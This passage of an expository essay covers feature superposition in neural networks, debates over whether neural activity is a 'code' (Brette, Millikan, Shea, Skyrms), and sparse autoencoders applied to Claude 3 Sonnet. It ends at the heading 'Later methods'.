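*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* takes its definition of superposition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. The definition requires overlapping directions and a single decoder that recovers every feature in the set with an *R*² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

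A feature in such a set is in linear superposition if some linear decoder reaches this score, and in nonlinear superposition if only nonlinear decoders do. With *p* = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the two features in one unit are in nonlinear superposition, because the ReLU decoder scores about 0.95 and the best linear one 0.5. Raising ε to 0.5 puts the same two features in linear superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* uses the definition to count recoverable features per dimension. For this unit with ε = 0.1, the count is 2 if the decoder may use a ReLU and 0 if it must be linear.

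Linear superposition sounds impossible, because a linear decoder cannot recover three independent quantities from two numbers. The features have to be correlated. Suppose that the third of three features is "red or green", and that the first two are "red" and "green", which are never on together. The third then always equals the sum of the other two. If their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activity is

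**h** = (2*f*₁ + *f*₂, *f*₁ + 2*f*₂)

and (2*h*₁ − *h*₂)/3, (2*h*₂ − *h*₁)/3 and (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/3 recover all three features exactly. A sceptic could reply that "red or green" is not a third feature, and the definition does not settle that, since it takes the list of features as given.

Real correlations are less regular, but they have a similar effect. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained networks with a ReLU on twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the networks arranged the features around a circle, as a purely linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, they arranged them in opposite pairs, which need the ReLU. The kind of superposition changed with the width of the layer, even on the same data.

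### How many units each decoder needs

Suppose a layer with *m* units represents *n* features, at most *k* of which are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that there is a clear gap between decoders in how large *m* must be.

If the decoder is one fixed linear map, *m* has to grow nearly with the square of *k*, because interference from the active features adds up. The total error stays below ε with *k* features active if any two directions overlap by less than ε/*k*. Random directions in *m* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*m*, so *m* must be on the order of *k*²/ε². Keeping the overlap this small for every pair adds a factor of log *n*.

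The paper shows that a better choice of directions cannot remove the roughly quadratic dependence on *k*. For a fixed ε, any encoder with a linear decoder needs a width *m* at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*). If *m* is much smaller, some feature's readout picks up interference greater than ε/*k* in magnitude from each of 2*k* other features. At least *k* of these contributions have the same sign, so when those features are active together, their combined interference exceeds ε.

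Sparse optimisation finds the feature values that reproduce the activity exactly and have the smallest total size. It needs only on the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*) units, which is linear in *k* apart from the logarithm. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activity is (0.6, 0.8). The first two features could produce it with values of 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 1.4, but the decoder selects the third, which produces it alone with a value of 1. If the first two features are both on with a value of 1, the activity is (1, 1), and the decoder wrongly gives 0.25 of the first and 1.25 of the third, because their total is 1.5 rather than 2. Two units are too few for two active features, and correct recovery is guaranteed only for wider layers with suitable directions.

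Both results require the decoder to succeed on every possible combination of *k* features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires only a high probability of success on any given combination. Interference from different features then has mixed signs and mostly cancels, so *k* random overlaps add up to about √(*k*/*m*) instead of *k*/√*m*. As a result, a linear decoder needs only on the order of *k* log *n* units.

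The formulas in the two papers show how much the choice of decoder matters. This example assumes a million features, no other noise, and a tolerance of 0.5, which is enough to tell whether an on-off feature is on.

| Features active at once | Enough units for every combination | Enough units for a 99% chance on a given combination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 1,500 |
| 20 | about 88,000 | about 3,100 |

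These widths are sufficient but may not be necessary. They show that much of the extra width linear decoding seems to need comes from requiring it to work in the worst case. But Vompa's probability also covers the random choice of directions, so the result doesn't guarantee that the directions a particular network has learned will work as well.

Learned directions are not random, and a linear decoder for them could score well on average but still fail on the unusual combinations of features that reasoning sometimes requires. For example, related words can help a decoder detect "Christmas" in ordinary text, but, as Vompa points out, they don't help with a phrase such as "Christmas in July". No decoder, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish combinations that produce the same activity. For instance, if three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and all are equally active, they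 cancel, and the activity is the same as when none is active.

### Do two networks have the same features?

Comparisons between networks raise the same issue. Researchers often give two networks, or a network and a brain, the same inputs and measure how similar their responses are, for instance by using a linear map to predict one set of activities from the other. Liu and colleagues show that such scores depend on both what a system represents and how it encodes it. If two networks contain the same *n* independent features but encode them in *m* units along unrelated random directions, two standard measures give a similarity of only about *m*/(*m* + *n*). For 100 units and 900 features, this is about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical.

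In a linear comparison of activities, two networks that share only some features can score higher than two that share all of them, if the second pair is more compressed. When Liu and colleagues decoded the sparse features and compared those instead, the similarity returned almost to 1, as long as the layers were wide enough for sparse recovery. The two methods therefore give opposite answers about whether the networks "represent the same things". However, this analysis makes the extreme assumption that the networks' feature directions are random and unrelated, and networks trained in similar ways may arrange their features more similarly.

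### Is the linear readout a natural choice?

The usual argument for linear readouts is that a unit in the next layer can compute one in a single step. Hewitt and Liang found a practical reason to prefer them: linear probes were much less able than nonlinear ones to memorise random tags. Vompa adds that linear codes tolerate error. A small disturbance of the activity changes each reading slightly, whereas in a compact code that lists the active features by number, one wrong digit can replace a feature with an unrelated one.

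Even with a linear decoder, it is somewhat ambiguous which direction belongs to a feature. Suppose green has the direction (1, 0) and square has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The weights (1, −0.75) read out green perfectly, because their dot product with the green direction is 1 and with the square direction is 0. The direction that adds green to the activity therefore differs from the direction that detects it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the two can be almost at right angles. A researcher who changes activity along the detecting direction may alter other features as well. In this example, adding (1, −0.75) to the activity would also lower the correct readout for square by about 0.94.

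The next layer isn't linear, since its units apply a ReLU or a similar function after the weighted sum. In the one-unit example, the ReLU raised the score from ½ to nearly 1. This is an objection to the linear standard, but it is weaker for yes-or-no questions, because a linear readout with a threshold can answer them as well as a ReLU unit can. If a ReLU unit is active exactly when a feature is present, the weighted sum inside it is higher for every input with the feature than for any input without it. For this reason, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* finds that adding a constant and a function such as ReLU to the decoder leaves the nearly quadratic requirement in place.

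The objection is much stronger when the decoder has two layers. In the four-unit code, a unit with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1.5 responds only to the pattern 1010, and similar weights can pick out any other single pattern. Four such units, one for each red object, and a fifth that adds their outputs can detect red however the objects are numbered. But the first four units are part of the sixteen-unit local code. The decoder has to rebuild that part to find red, so one could say that the later layers compute the colour rather than read it. If the whole later network counts as the decoder, the distinction between reading and computing disappears, and every layer that loses no information would represent everything the network eventually computes.

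There may be useful decoders between these extremes. Interpretability researchers look for features using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe activity vectors as combinations of a few directions. Vompa notes that a standard sparse autoencoder reads each feature with a single weighted sum and a simple nonlinearity, so it has roughly the limits of a linear decoder. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can in principle carry out sparse decoding in several steps. A language model might therefore use features that are packed too densely for standard sparse autoencoders to find, though this has not been observed. To look for such features, Vompa built an autoencoder that corrects its first estimate over several steps.

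A linear standard can also overstate what a layer represents. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* observes that a next layer with a few thousand units computes only a few thousand weighted sums, even if a million features are linearly readable from the layer before it. A linear probe shows that a unit with suitable weights could detect a feature, but the network may have no such unit.

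## Whether a neural code needs a sender and a receiver

When a probe can detect a feature that no later unit detects, only the researcher is decoding it. A telegraph operator, by contrast, encodes a message in Morse so that a second operator can decode it, and both use the same table of dots and dashes. Neuroscientists borrow this vocabulary when they say that a cell encodes the direction of a movement, but they often don't specify what sends the message or what receives it.

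Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication specifies both a sender and a receiver. *Letting the Brain Speak for itself* (2011) explains that the theory measures how accurately the receiver can recover the sender's message by selecting one element from a predefined set. The number of bits a signal carries is therefore relative to that set. Neuroscientists came to treat a neuron's input and output as the two ends of a communication channel, and in 1968 Perkel and Bullock listed 15 aspects of spike trains that might serve as codes.

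*Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) objects that the brain is not a channel with well-defined sources and receivers. Researchers have to choose whether to decode the whole brain, the cortex or some smaller region, and how finely to measure its activity. What they decode may be meaningful to them but not from the brain's own perspective.

### Brette's argument

The neuroscientist Romain Brette argued in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) that talk of neural codes is often misleading, and 27 commentaries followed. Two of his critics, Barack and Jaegle, note in *Codes, Functions, and Causes* (2019) that he finds three ideas in the concept of a code: neural activity corresponds to something outside the brain, it represents that thing, and it plays a causal role in behaviour as a code for that thing. Brette accepts the correspondence but thinks it doesn't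 establish representation or causality.

If a cell's firing rate varies with the orientation of a bar on a screen, one can infer the orientation from the rate. In his blog post *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*, Brette points out that one does this by looking up the rate on the tuning curve from the experiment, and he concludes that "codes" has no more empirical content here than "varies". Cells in the heart also fire faster when a person runs, yet few people would say that they encode running speed. The commentators Schultz and Gava reply that treating heart cells this way would not be a reasonable coding analysis. Brette answers that they need to explain what makes an analysis reasonable.

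He then argues that a measured code depends on experimental details that the activity doesn't carry. Suppose a light-sensitive cell's firing rate is the brightness of a light multiplied by the cell's sensitivity to the light's colour, which is 0.8 for green and 0.4 for red. If an experimenter keeps the brightness at 50, the cell fires at 40 spikes per second for green and 20 for red. With both colours equally likely, the rate carries 1 bit about colour. If the brightness is instead equally likely to be 25 or 50, a rate of 20 can come from a dim green light or a bright red one, and the rate carries only half a bit about colour. A rate of 20 meant red in the first case only because the experimenter had fixed the brightness, which can't be determined from the cell's activity.

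A second cell with sensitivities of 0.4 and 0.8 would remove this ambiguity because, at any brightness, the first cell fires twice as fast as the second for green and half as fast for red. Population codes can therefore depend less on experimental details than single cells do, though tinted room lighting, for example, could bring the ambiguity back. In their commentary, Lehky and Sereno proposed relying on population responses and the relations among them. Brette replied that a vector of rates has the same problem as a single rate. The observer notices the two-to-one ratio, but the cells only produce it, so something else in the brain would have to respond to it.

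The brain also has no independent access to the variable it supposedly decodes. It has only the spikes, while an experimenter has the stimulus as well. Brette compares the brain to someone who finds a papyrus of hieroglyphs before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone. The text is informative only to a reader who knows how hieroglyphs correspond to another language and understands that language. Many sensory neurons also adapt, so their firing slows while a stimulus stays the same. An experimenter can take this into account, but if the brain decodes the signal, something has to adjust its decoding as the code changes.

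This leads to a regress. In *Neural coding*, his reply to the commentaries, Brette (2019) presents it in the words of Mirski and Bickhard. An encoding needs an interpreter who already represents both ends of the correspondence and the correspondence itself. To decode 20 spikes as "red", a part of the brain would need some representation of red. If that representation is another code, it needs another interpreter, and so on, so the theory assumes the ability it was supposed to explain.

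*Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective* (2012) avoids the outside variable by defining decoding entirely in terms of activity, because the brain has access only to activity patterns. Each stimulus has an ideal pattern, which the decoder must recover after noise has changed it. In the six-unit code, for example, the colour patterns are 110, 101, 011 and 000, and any two differ in two units. If noise turns 110 into 100, a decoder can detect the error because 100 is not the pattern for any colour, but it cannot correct the error because 110, 101 and 000 are equally close to 100. This definition specifies what the brain could do without seeing the stimulus. But only the original mapping from stimuli to patterns links 110 to green, so the regress returns if the brain has to use that mapping too.

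### What the commentators defended

Several commentators accepted part of this. De-Wit and colleagues, whom Brette quotes, agree that researchers often test what they themselves can decode from neural activity, when they should ask what the brain might be able to decode. Brette thinks this still keeps too much of the coding metaphor. A decoder in the literal sense turns a signal back into the original message, but the brain doesn't turn its activity back into an angle in degrees.

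Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, agrees that a receiver in the head who decodes signals would be a homunculus, a little person inside the person. But he thinks calling activity along the sensory pathways a code is harmless. He says that to show the word matters, Brette would have to find an ability that we cannot explain causally as long as we call this activity a code. He adds that Brette's own talk of representations raises the same question: "representation of what, to whom?"

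Brette concedes that the communication metaphor can suit the senses. The optic nerve is a bottleneck through which activity flows mostly in one direction, so it makes sense to ask how much noise or redundancy its signals contain. He resists extending the metaphor to cognition. The mind may construct a category such as "tree", in which case the world contains no ready-made message about trees to be sent.

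A case he cites partly meets Harnad's challenge. Many mammals locate high-pitched sounds by the difference in loudness between their ears. For decades, researchers thought cells in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem, encoded this difference because the cells' firing rates varied with it. A 2018 study by Franken and colleagues found that experimenters had mistakenly recorded from local interneurons instead of the principal cells, which send signals to other areas. The principal cells fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side, so researchers had missed them. Brette blames the coding narrative for the mistake. Such mistakes are at least more likely when nobody asks which cells receive the signal.

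*Modest and immodest neural codes* (2019) accepts an argument like Brette's against the "immodest" codes that neuroscientists impute to the signals they study, but defends "modest" codes, which neurons may learn themselves. For instance, a neuron's response might come to depend on how its input cells usually fire together, even though the neuron has no access to the experimenter's variables. The commentary warns, however, that modest codes probably explain only a limited amount.

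### Parts and wholes

Barack and Jaegle defend coding as one form of analysis by decomposition, in which a theorist explains an ability by dividing it among simpler parts. They take Brette to hold that only the whole organism has functions, since only it has goals. They reply that biologists routinely assign functions to organs, as when they say the heart's function is to circulate blood, and that some notions of function don't involve goals. A theorist can also define encoding and decoding in terms of variables that matter to the organism's survival.

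Barack and Jaegle limit their reply to Brette's causal argument, but it also suggests a way to stop the regress. With each round of decomposition, the parts have fewer psychological properties, until the smallest parts have none and neuroscience can describe them without mentioning minds. A reader inside the head is not a problem if it is made of simpler readers, the simplest of which is a cell that fires when its input exceeds a threshold. This assumes that the decomposition can be completed. Barack and Jaegle themselves say that someone still has to determine what the messages are about.

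Brette objects that coding describes a one-way causal chain from stimulus to behaviour, whereas brain cells influence each other in loops and behaviour changes the next stimulus. Barack and Jaegle call this a category mistake, because the steps in an analysis need not match the order of causes in the brain. They add that one-way links between pairs of elements can form a loop, and that step-by-step models approximate many looped systems well.

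Brette answers with the example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two would turn if the third were removed, but all three are stuck, because touching gears must turn in opposite directions and three gears cannot all turn opposite to one another. Someone who studied each pair alone would miss this. The example shows that the arrangement matters as well as the parts. But the explanation of why the gears are stuck uses only the rule for each pair and a list of which gears touch, so Barack and Jaegle could count it as a successful decomposition.

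He calls the picture he opposes the "bureaucratic model" of the brain. In it, an official fills in a form, perhaps for the orientation of an edge, and passes it to another official, who reads it later. Reading doesn't affect the form, and the timing doesn't matter. Spikes, by contrast, are brief events that immediately affect other cells. A firing rate is an average that an experimenter calculates, and no neuron handles it as such. A theory of neural codes can avoid this objection only if its receiver is something that spikes act on directly.

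### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to explain how words could acquire conventional meanings without people first using words to agree on them. In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms showed that the players need no intentions or understanding, so cells or bacteria could play.

In the simplest game, the world is in one of two equally likely states. The sender produces signal A or B, depending on the state, and the receiver performs act 1 or act 2, depending only on the signal. Both players receive a payoff of 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. Each player has four possible rules, and the table gives the average payoff for every combination.

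| Sender's rule | A → act 1, B → act 2 | A → act 2, B → act 1 | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 → A, state 2 → B | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| State 1 → B, state 2 → A | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two of the sixteen combinations are perfect. A goes with state 1 in one and with state 2 in the other. Nothing about A makes it better suited to either state, so its meaning depends on which combination the players reach.

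They can reach one by simple reinforcement. Give the sender an urn for each state, with one ball marked A and one marked B. Give the receiver an urn for each signal, with one ball for each act. The players draw from the relevant urns and put the balls back, and after a success each adds another ball of the kind just drawn. Suppose that the first success is state 1, signal A, act 1. The chance of success in state 1 then rises from ½ to

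⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ½ ≈ 0.61

In state 2, the two signals are still equally likely, but A now leads to act 2 with probability ⅓, while B still does so with probability ½. Successes in state 2 are therefore more likely to involve B, and each success strengthens the link between state 2 and B. Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that this process reaches one of the two perfect combinations with probability 1. If one state is much more common than the other, learning can instead get stuck with a receiver that always performs the same act.

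Skyrms measures a signal's informational content by how much it changes the probability of each state. In the first perfect combination, signal A raises the probability of state 1 from ½ to 1, which is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit in favour of state 1. He measures the signal's content about acts in the same way. Payoffs matter because they cause the correlation between signals and states. If act 1 had the highest payoff in both states, the receiver could always perform it, and a sender whose signals varied with the state would have no advantage.

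This answers Brette's regress. The receiver has no access to the state and no table linking A to state 1, and it needs no prior representation of A or state 1. It has only a disposition to perform act 1 after A, which grew stronger because act 1 tended to be rewarded after A. It learns from the consequences of its acts, so unlike the papyrus reader, it doesn't need to know a second language.

A signalling game explains how a signal comes to mean one of the available states, but it doesn't explain why those are the right states, because the theorist specifies the states, acts and payoffs in advance. Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) argue in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* that coding is an insufficient guide for building a system that learns to reach goals in a complex, changing environment. In Brette's summary of their commentary, an agent that acts on its environment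 also changes what it encounters, so there is no predetermined set of stimuli to encode.

### Consumers and exploited relations

Skyrms's measure assigns informational content even to a signal the receiver ignores, since the sender's rule alone fixes the correlation with states. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and later work, Ruth Millikan bases content on what consumers do with a signal. On her view, the signal and the consumer's response to it persisted because the response was useful in a particular way. The signal means, roughly, whatever condition had to hold for the response to be useful in that way.

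In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver that detects danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. Suppose that danger is present 1% of the time and that a splash raises its probability to 10%. By Skyrms's measure, a splash carries log₂(0.10/0.01) ≈ 3.3 bits in favour of danger, although nine in ten splashes are false alarms. For Millikan, the splash means danger, because taking cover helped beavers survive only when danger was present, and those occasions explain why beavers still respond to splashes. A signal can therefore mean something that is usually absent when the signal occurs, and a false alarm counts as an error.

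The content of a neural signal depends on whether a theorist emphasises the sender or the receiver. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. For Millikan, who emphasises the receiver, the frog's signal means roughly that there is food, since snapping at something inedible never helped the frog. Karen Neander, another philosopher who bases content on biological function, emphasises the sender. She ties content to what the visual cells have the function of responding to, so the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. If the frog snaps at a plastic pellet, the signal is false on Millikan's view and true on Neander's.

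Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) doesn't require theorists to identify a separate consumer for each representation. Shea begins with a system's task functions, which are outcomes that the system produces robustly in varied conditions and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. The system's internal states relate to the world in many ways. A state might correlate with an external condition, or the relations among several states might mirror relations among places. Such a relation helps to determine content only if the system exploits it, meaning that the relation helps to explain how internal processing achieves the task function. The firing of heart cells correlates with running speed, but if nothing in the body uses that correlation to achieve some outcome, the cells don't represent speed.

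These accounts can describe a reflex that Brette uses to argue against neural coding. When a muscle stretches, a sensory neuron fires and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. Brette points out that one can explain this by showing that the circuit and the muscle together have a stable resting point, without a code for stretch or a subtraction of actual from desired length. Millikan could accept this explanation and add that the spikes mean both "the muscle is stretched" and "contract it", because contraction helps only if the muscle is stretched. If an experimenter stimulates the sensory neuron with a current, the muscle contracts when it shouldn't, and the spikes are a false signal. Giving the spikes this meaning explains why the contraction counts as a mistake, though it doesn't help predict it.

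By the end of the exchange, Brette is close to this position. He says he never rejected representations, only their identification with codes, and he looks favourably on what the commentator Cisek calls "pragmatic representations", patterns of activity that guide an animal's interaction with the world instead of describing it. Brette would prefer to speak of representational processes, and admits that this view raises more problems than it solves. He and the consumer theorists still disagree about whether an encoded message is a good model for such activity, but both avoid the regress by appealing to the activity's effects instead of to a reader.

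### One pattern in a layered network

The sender and receiver are easier to find in an artificial network, since every connection is known. Suppose a robot in a packing shed has to press a button when a lime passes and switch on a lamp when any fruit passes. Its trainers correct the weights after each mistake. In training, all green objects are limes, all red ones are apples, and nothing blue or black is a fruit. A middle layer codes colour with units A, B and C of the six-unit code, so a green object produces the pattern 110 and a red one 101. The button unit adds the values of A and B and switches on when the sum exceeds 1.5. The lamp unit takes input only from A.

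Each candidate for sender or receiver suggests a different content for 110.

| Party | How it is connected to the pattern | Content of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer, as sender | Its activity produces the pattern | Light of a certain kind is reaching the camera |
| Button unit, as receiver | The pattern triggers a press, which was correct for limes | There is a lime: press |
| Lamp unit, as receiver | The pattern switches on the lamp, which was correct for fruit | There is a fruit: switch on the lamp |
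| Training process, as receiver | Under the delta rule, only weights from active units change | After an error, adjust the connections from A and B |
| Researcher, as receiver | A decoder trained on colour labels maps the pattern to a label | There is a green object |

If a green ball passes, the robot presses the button and switches on the lamp. The pattern is then true according to the researcher and in relation to the earlier layer, but false in relation to the button and lamp units. People who disagree about whether the middle layer misrepresented the ball may agree about every weight and activity level but judge the pattern in relation to different parties.

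Shea's account also favours reading 110 as "lime" in the button task. Pressing in response to 110 succeeded because limes were present, and its correlation with green helps explain that success only because the green things happened to be limes. Someone who thinks, like Neander, that the middle layer's function is to respond to colour would say 110 means "green". The difference matters if the trainers later add green balls and want to know whether the middle layer or the button unit is at fault for a wrong press.

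In this example, the training process receives the pattern while it runs, because its corrections depend on which units are active. It also supplies the payoffs that give the pattern its meaning for the two later units. The payoffs stop when training ends, but on Millikan's and Shea's accounts the content remains because it depends on history. If someone happened to type in the same weights at random, the new network would behave identically but have no such history. On both accounts its pattern would at first have no content, although by Skyrms's measure it would carry the same information as long as the same objects passed the camera.

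The choice of receiver also determines which patterns count as different signals. The patterns 101 for red and 011 for blue both give the button unit a sum of 1, so they are the same signal for that unit. In general, if *W* is the matrix of weights into the next layer, the patterns **h** and **h** + **v** are the same signal for that layer whenever *W***v** = 0. If connections skip a layer, as they do in many artificial networks and in the brain, a later receiver may respond to differences that do not affect the next layer.

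Single units can also be senders. Skyrms describes games in which several senders each distinguish only some of the states and the receiver combines their signals. If units A and B are separate senders, A signals "green or red" and B signals "green or blue", and the button unit responds only when both signal, which happens only for green. The parts of a distributed pattern can therefore have their own contents. These contents depend on the receiver, because A's activity is a complete signal for the lamp unit but only half of one for the button unit.

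### Can weights represent anything?

Van Gelder's clearest cases of distributed representation were weights that store many contents at once. Weights don't seem to fit sender-receiver accounts, because they send no message while the network runs. In a signalling game they correspond to the players' rules, and a rule such as "perform act 1 after signal A" is not a signal. William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that states that merely dispose a network to turn certain inputs into certain outputs don't function as representations in any robust sense.

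Over a longer period, however, weights can carry a message from the past to the present. Suppose a second shed packs plums, the only blue objects there, and training there gives the button unit weights of 0, 1 and 1 instead of 1, 1 and 0. There are now two states of the world, since the fruit to press for may be green or blue. The two weight settings are the signals, and the two policies, pressing for green and pressing for blue, are the acts. The payoffs are the same as in the simplest game. The training process is the sender, and the button unit, which responds to every later object according to its weights, is the receiver.

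By Skyrms's measure, the weights carry 1 bit about which shed the robot trained in, if the two sheds are equally likely. Millikan and Shea would also require a history that explains why the weights correspond to the sheds. For brains, natural selection could provide that history, since it may have favoured ways of changing connections that produced useful behaviour in different environments. Engineers keep methods of training artificial networks for similar reasons. On all three accounts, weights can then represent a lasting fact about the environment, such as that green things are limes, but not the object now passing the camera. If engineers fixed the weights at the factory and experience couldn't change them, the weights would carry information only about the engineers' choices and the conditions they had designed for.

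Ramsey could reply that this counts too many things as representations. A footpath shows where people have walked, and later walkers follow it, so it might count as a message too. Millikan and Shea can exclude an ordinary footpath if selection or learning did not preserve the path-making process for the guidance it gives walkers. But an ant trail, which ants reinforce with scent and use to find food, would qualify. Whether that result is acceptable depends on how strict a notion of representation one wants.

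The weights in the earlier eight-weight memory don't determine which pairs it learned, so they cannot signal this either. They can still have more than one content. If recalling **y**₁ from **x**₁ and recalling **y**₂ from **x**₂ each contributed to the system's success, the same eight weights represent both pairings, as van Gelder's definition requires. The memory would also output (6, 8) for the input (1, 1, 0, 0), but on Millikan's and Shea's accounts, the weights don't represent that pairing if producing it never contributed to success.

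## What shows that a network has and uses a feature

To apply Millikan's or Shea's account to a brain or a large language model, researchers first have to find out which activity patterns have which effects. Decoding alone cannot show this. Methods that break activity into features have the further weakness of returning a list of features whether or not the network has such parts.

### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

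Pohl and colleagues distinguish four dimensions of the evidence that a neural response represents a feature. In their example, an experimenter shows someone apples, records a response *r* in their brain and notes which apples they eat. The experimenter wants to know whether *r* represents ripeness (*s*) or some other feature (*n*), such as colour.

- The response is sensitive to ripeness if it carries information about ripeness.
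- It is specific to ripeness if ripeness explains most of its variation.
- It is invariant to colour if colour makes no difference to it among equally ripe apples.
- It is functional if the brain uses its information about ripeness, for instance to decide whether to eat.

The first three have measures that run from 0 to 1. In the formulas below, *I* is mutual information, *H* is entropy (the average number of bits needed to specify something), and "∣" means "given". The numbers come from an invented case in which half the apples are ripe, 80% of the ripe ones are red and 80% of the unripe ones are green. A "colour cell" fires for all red apples and no green ones. A "ripeness cell" fires for 80% of ripe apples and 20% of unripe ones, whatever their colour.

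| Measure | Formula | Colour cell | Ripeness cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to ripeness | *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Specificity to ripeness | *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Invariance to colour | 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* ∣ *s*) / *H*(*r* ∣ *s*) | 0 | 1 |
| Sensitivity to ripeness at a fixed colour | *I*(*s*; *r* ∣ *n*) / *H*(*s* ∣ *n*) | 0 | 0.25 |

A decoder would judge ripeness equally well from either cell, and only the measures that involve colour differ between the two cells. Pohl and colleagues therefore warn that an experiment can mislead if it leaves out a relevant feature. They recommend using a kind of apple that can be green even when ripe, so that colour and ripeness can vary independently.

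The measures also depend on which response the researcher chooses. In all four codes, if *r* is the whole pattern for one of Thorpe's sixteen objects, its sensitivity to colour is 2/2 = 1, its specificity to colour is 2/4 = 0.5 and its invariance to shape is 0. If *r* is the green unit of the eight-unit code, its sensitivity to colour is about 0.41 and its specificity to colour is 1.

None of these measures shows that the brain uses the response. Activity might spill over from the cells that guide the decision into a neighbouring area. That area would carry information about ripeness and even predict whether the person eats, but it would not influence the decision. Because an unobserved cause can always explain such a correlation, Pohl and colleagues regard direct interventions as particularly valuable. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons in a motion-sensitive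 area of monkeys' brains. The monkeys then more often reported seeing motion in the direction to which those neurons responded most strongly.

Research on number shows how the four dimensions combine. Neurons in the parietal cortex, near the top and back of the brain, change their firing rate with the number of items an animal sees. These neurons also seem to be functional, since magnetic stimulation of parietal areas impairs people's processing of number, and monkeys stopped responding to number when researchers inactivated number-sensitive neurons with a drug. Their invariance is disputed. Some studies found similar responses to number whether the items were seen or heard, but a 2013 brain-imaging study found that the number a patch of cortex responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items. The area may therefore represent a mixture of number and size. Pohl and colleagues suggest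 that the findings might fit a population code from which the brain extracts number alone only when a task requires it.

### How sparse autoencoders estimate directions

Neuroscientists often begin with a feature and look for a response to it. Researchers who study language models usually have no list of features to begin with, so they need a method that proposes some. The most common one is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activity vector **h** from a few learned directions. Its middle layer is much wider than the layer it describes. Each unit in that middle layer, called a latent, has a value *f*ᵢ and a direction **d**ᵢ:

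*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **h** + *b*ᵢ)

**ĥ** = **c** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ

The weights **e**ᵢ determine when the latent switches on, *b*ᵢ and **c** are learned constants, and **ĥ** is the reconstruction. The set of directions is the dictionary. In the version that *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes, training minimises the average of

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the other is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many latents active. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce it by combining tiny values with very long directions. The constant λ sets how much error the researcher will accept in return for fewer active latents.

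The penalty also shrinks the values. Suppose an activity vector is exactly *a* times a single direction of length 1, and the autoencoder gives that direction the value *f*. The loss is then (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the autoencoder gives 0.9 for a true value of 1, and it sets any value below 0.1 to zero. Later designs reduce this shrinkage, for example by keeping only a fixed number of the largest values instead of penalising their size.

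The researcher also chooses the number of latents, so this number is not a count of the network's features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, made this point about their 30 million latents.

### Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024

Before 2024, it was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that researchers at Anthropic had trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

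| Latents | Share that never switched on in 10 million tokens | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| About 4 million | 35% | 2 |
| About 34 million | 65% | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activity.

Many latents seemed to have a clear meaning. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Most latents did not simply copy a neuron. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

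The researchers checked four of the interpretations by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages that activated each latent. Passages that activated a latent strongly fitted its proposed meaning, but weak activations were less specific. They found it harder to test whether a latent activates whenever its concept is present.

They also changed the values of latents while the model was running. One latent was active for many kinds of error in computer code. When they held it at three times its usual maximum, the model produced an error message for code that had no error. At a large negative value, the model answered as if faulty code were correct. Another latent responded to functions that add numbers, and raising it made the model report that code for multiplying 1 by 2 would output 3.

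The dictionaries were clearly incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended on how often it occurred in the text. They estimated that finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working latents. They thought that the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding them all would probably take more computing power than training the model had. They also noted that the reconstruction can still capture a concept without its own latent, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together specify New York City.

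### Later methods

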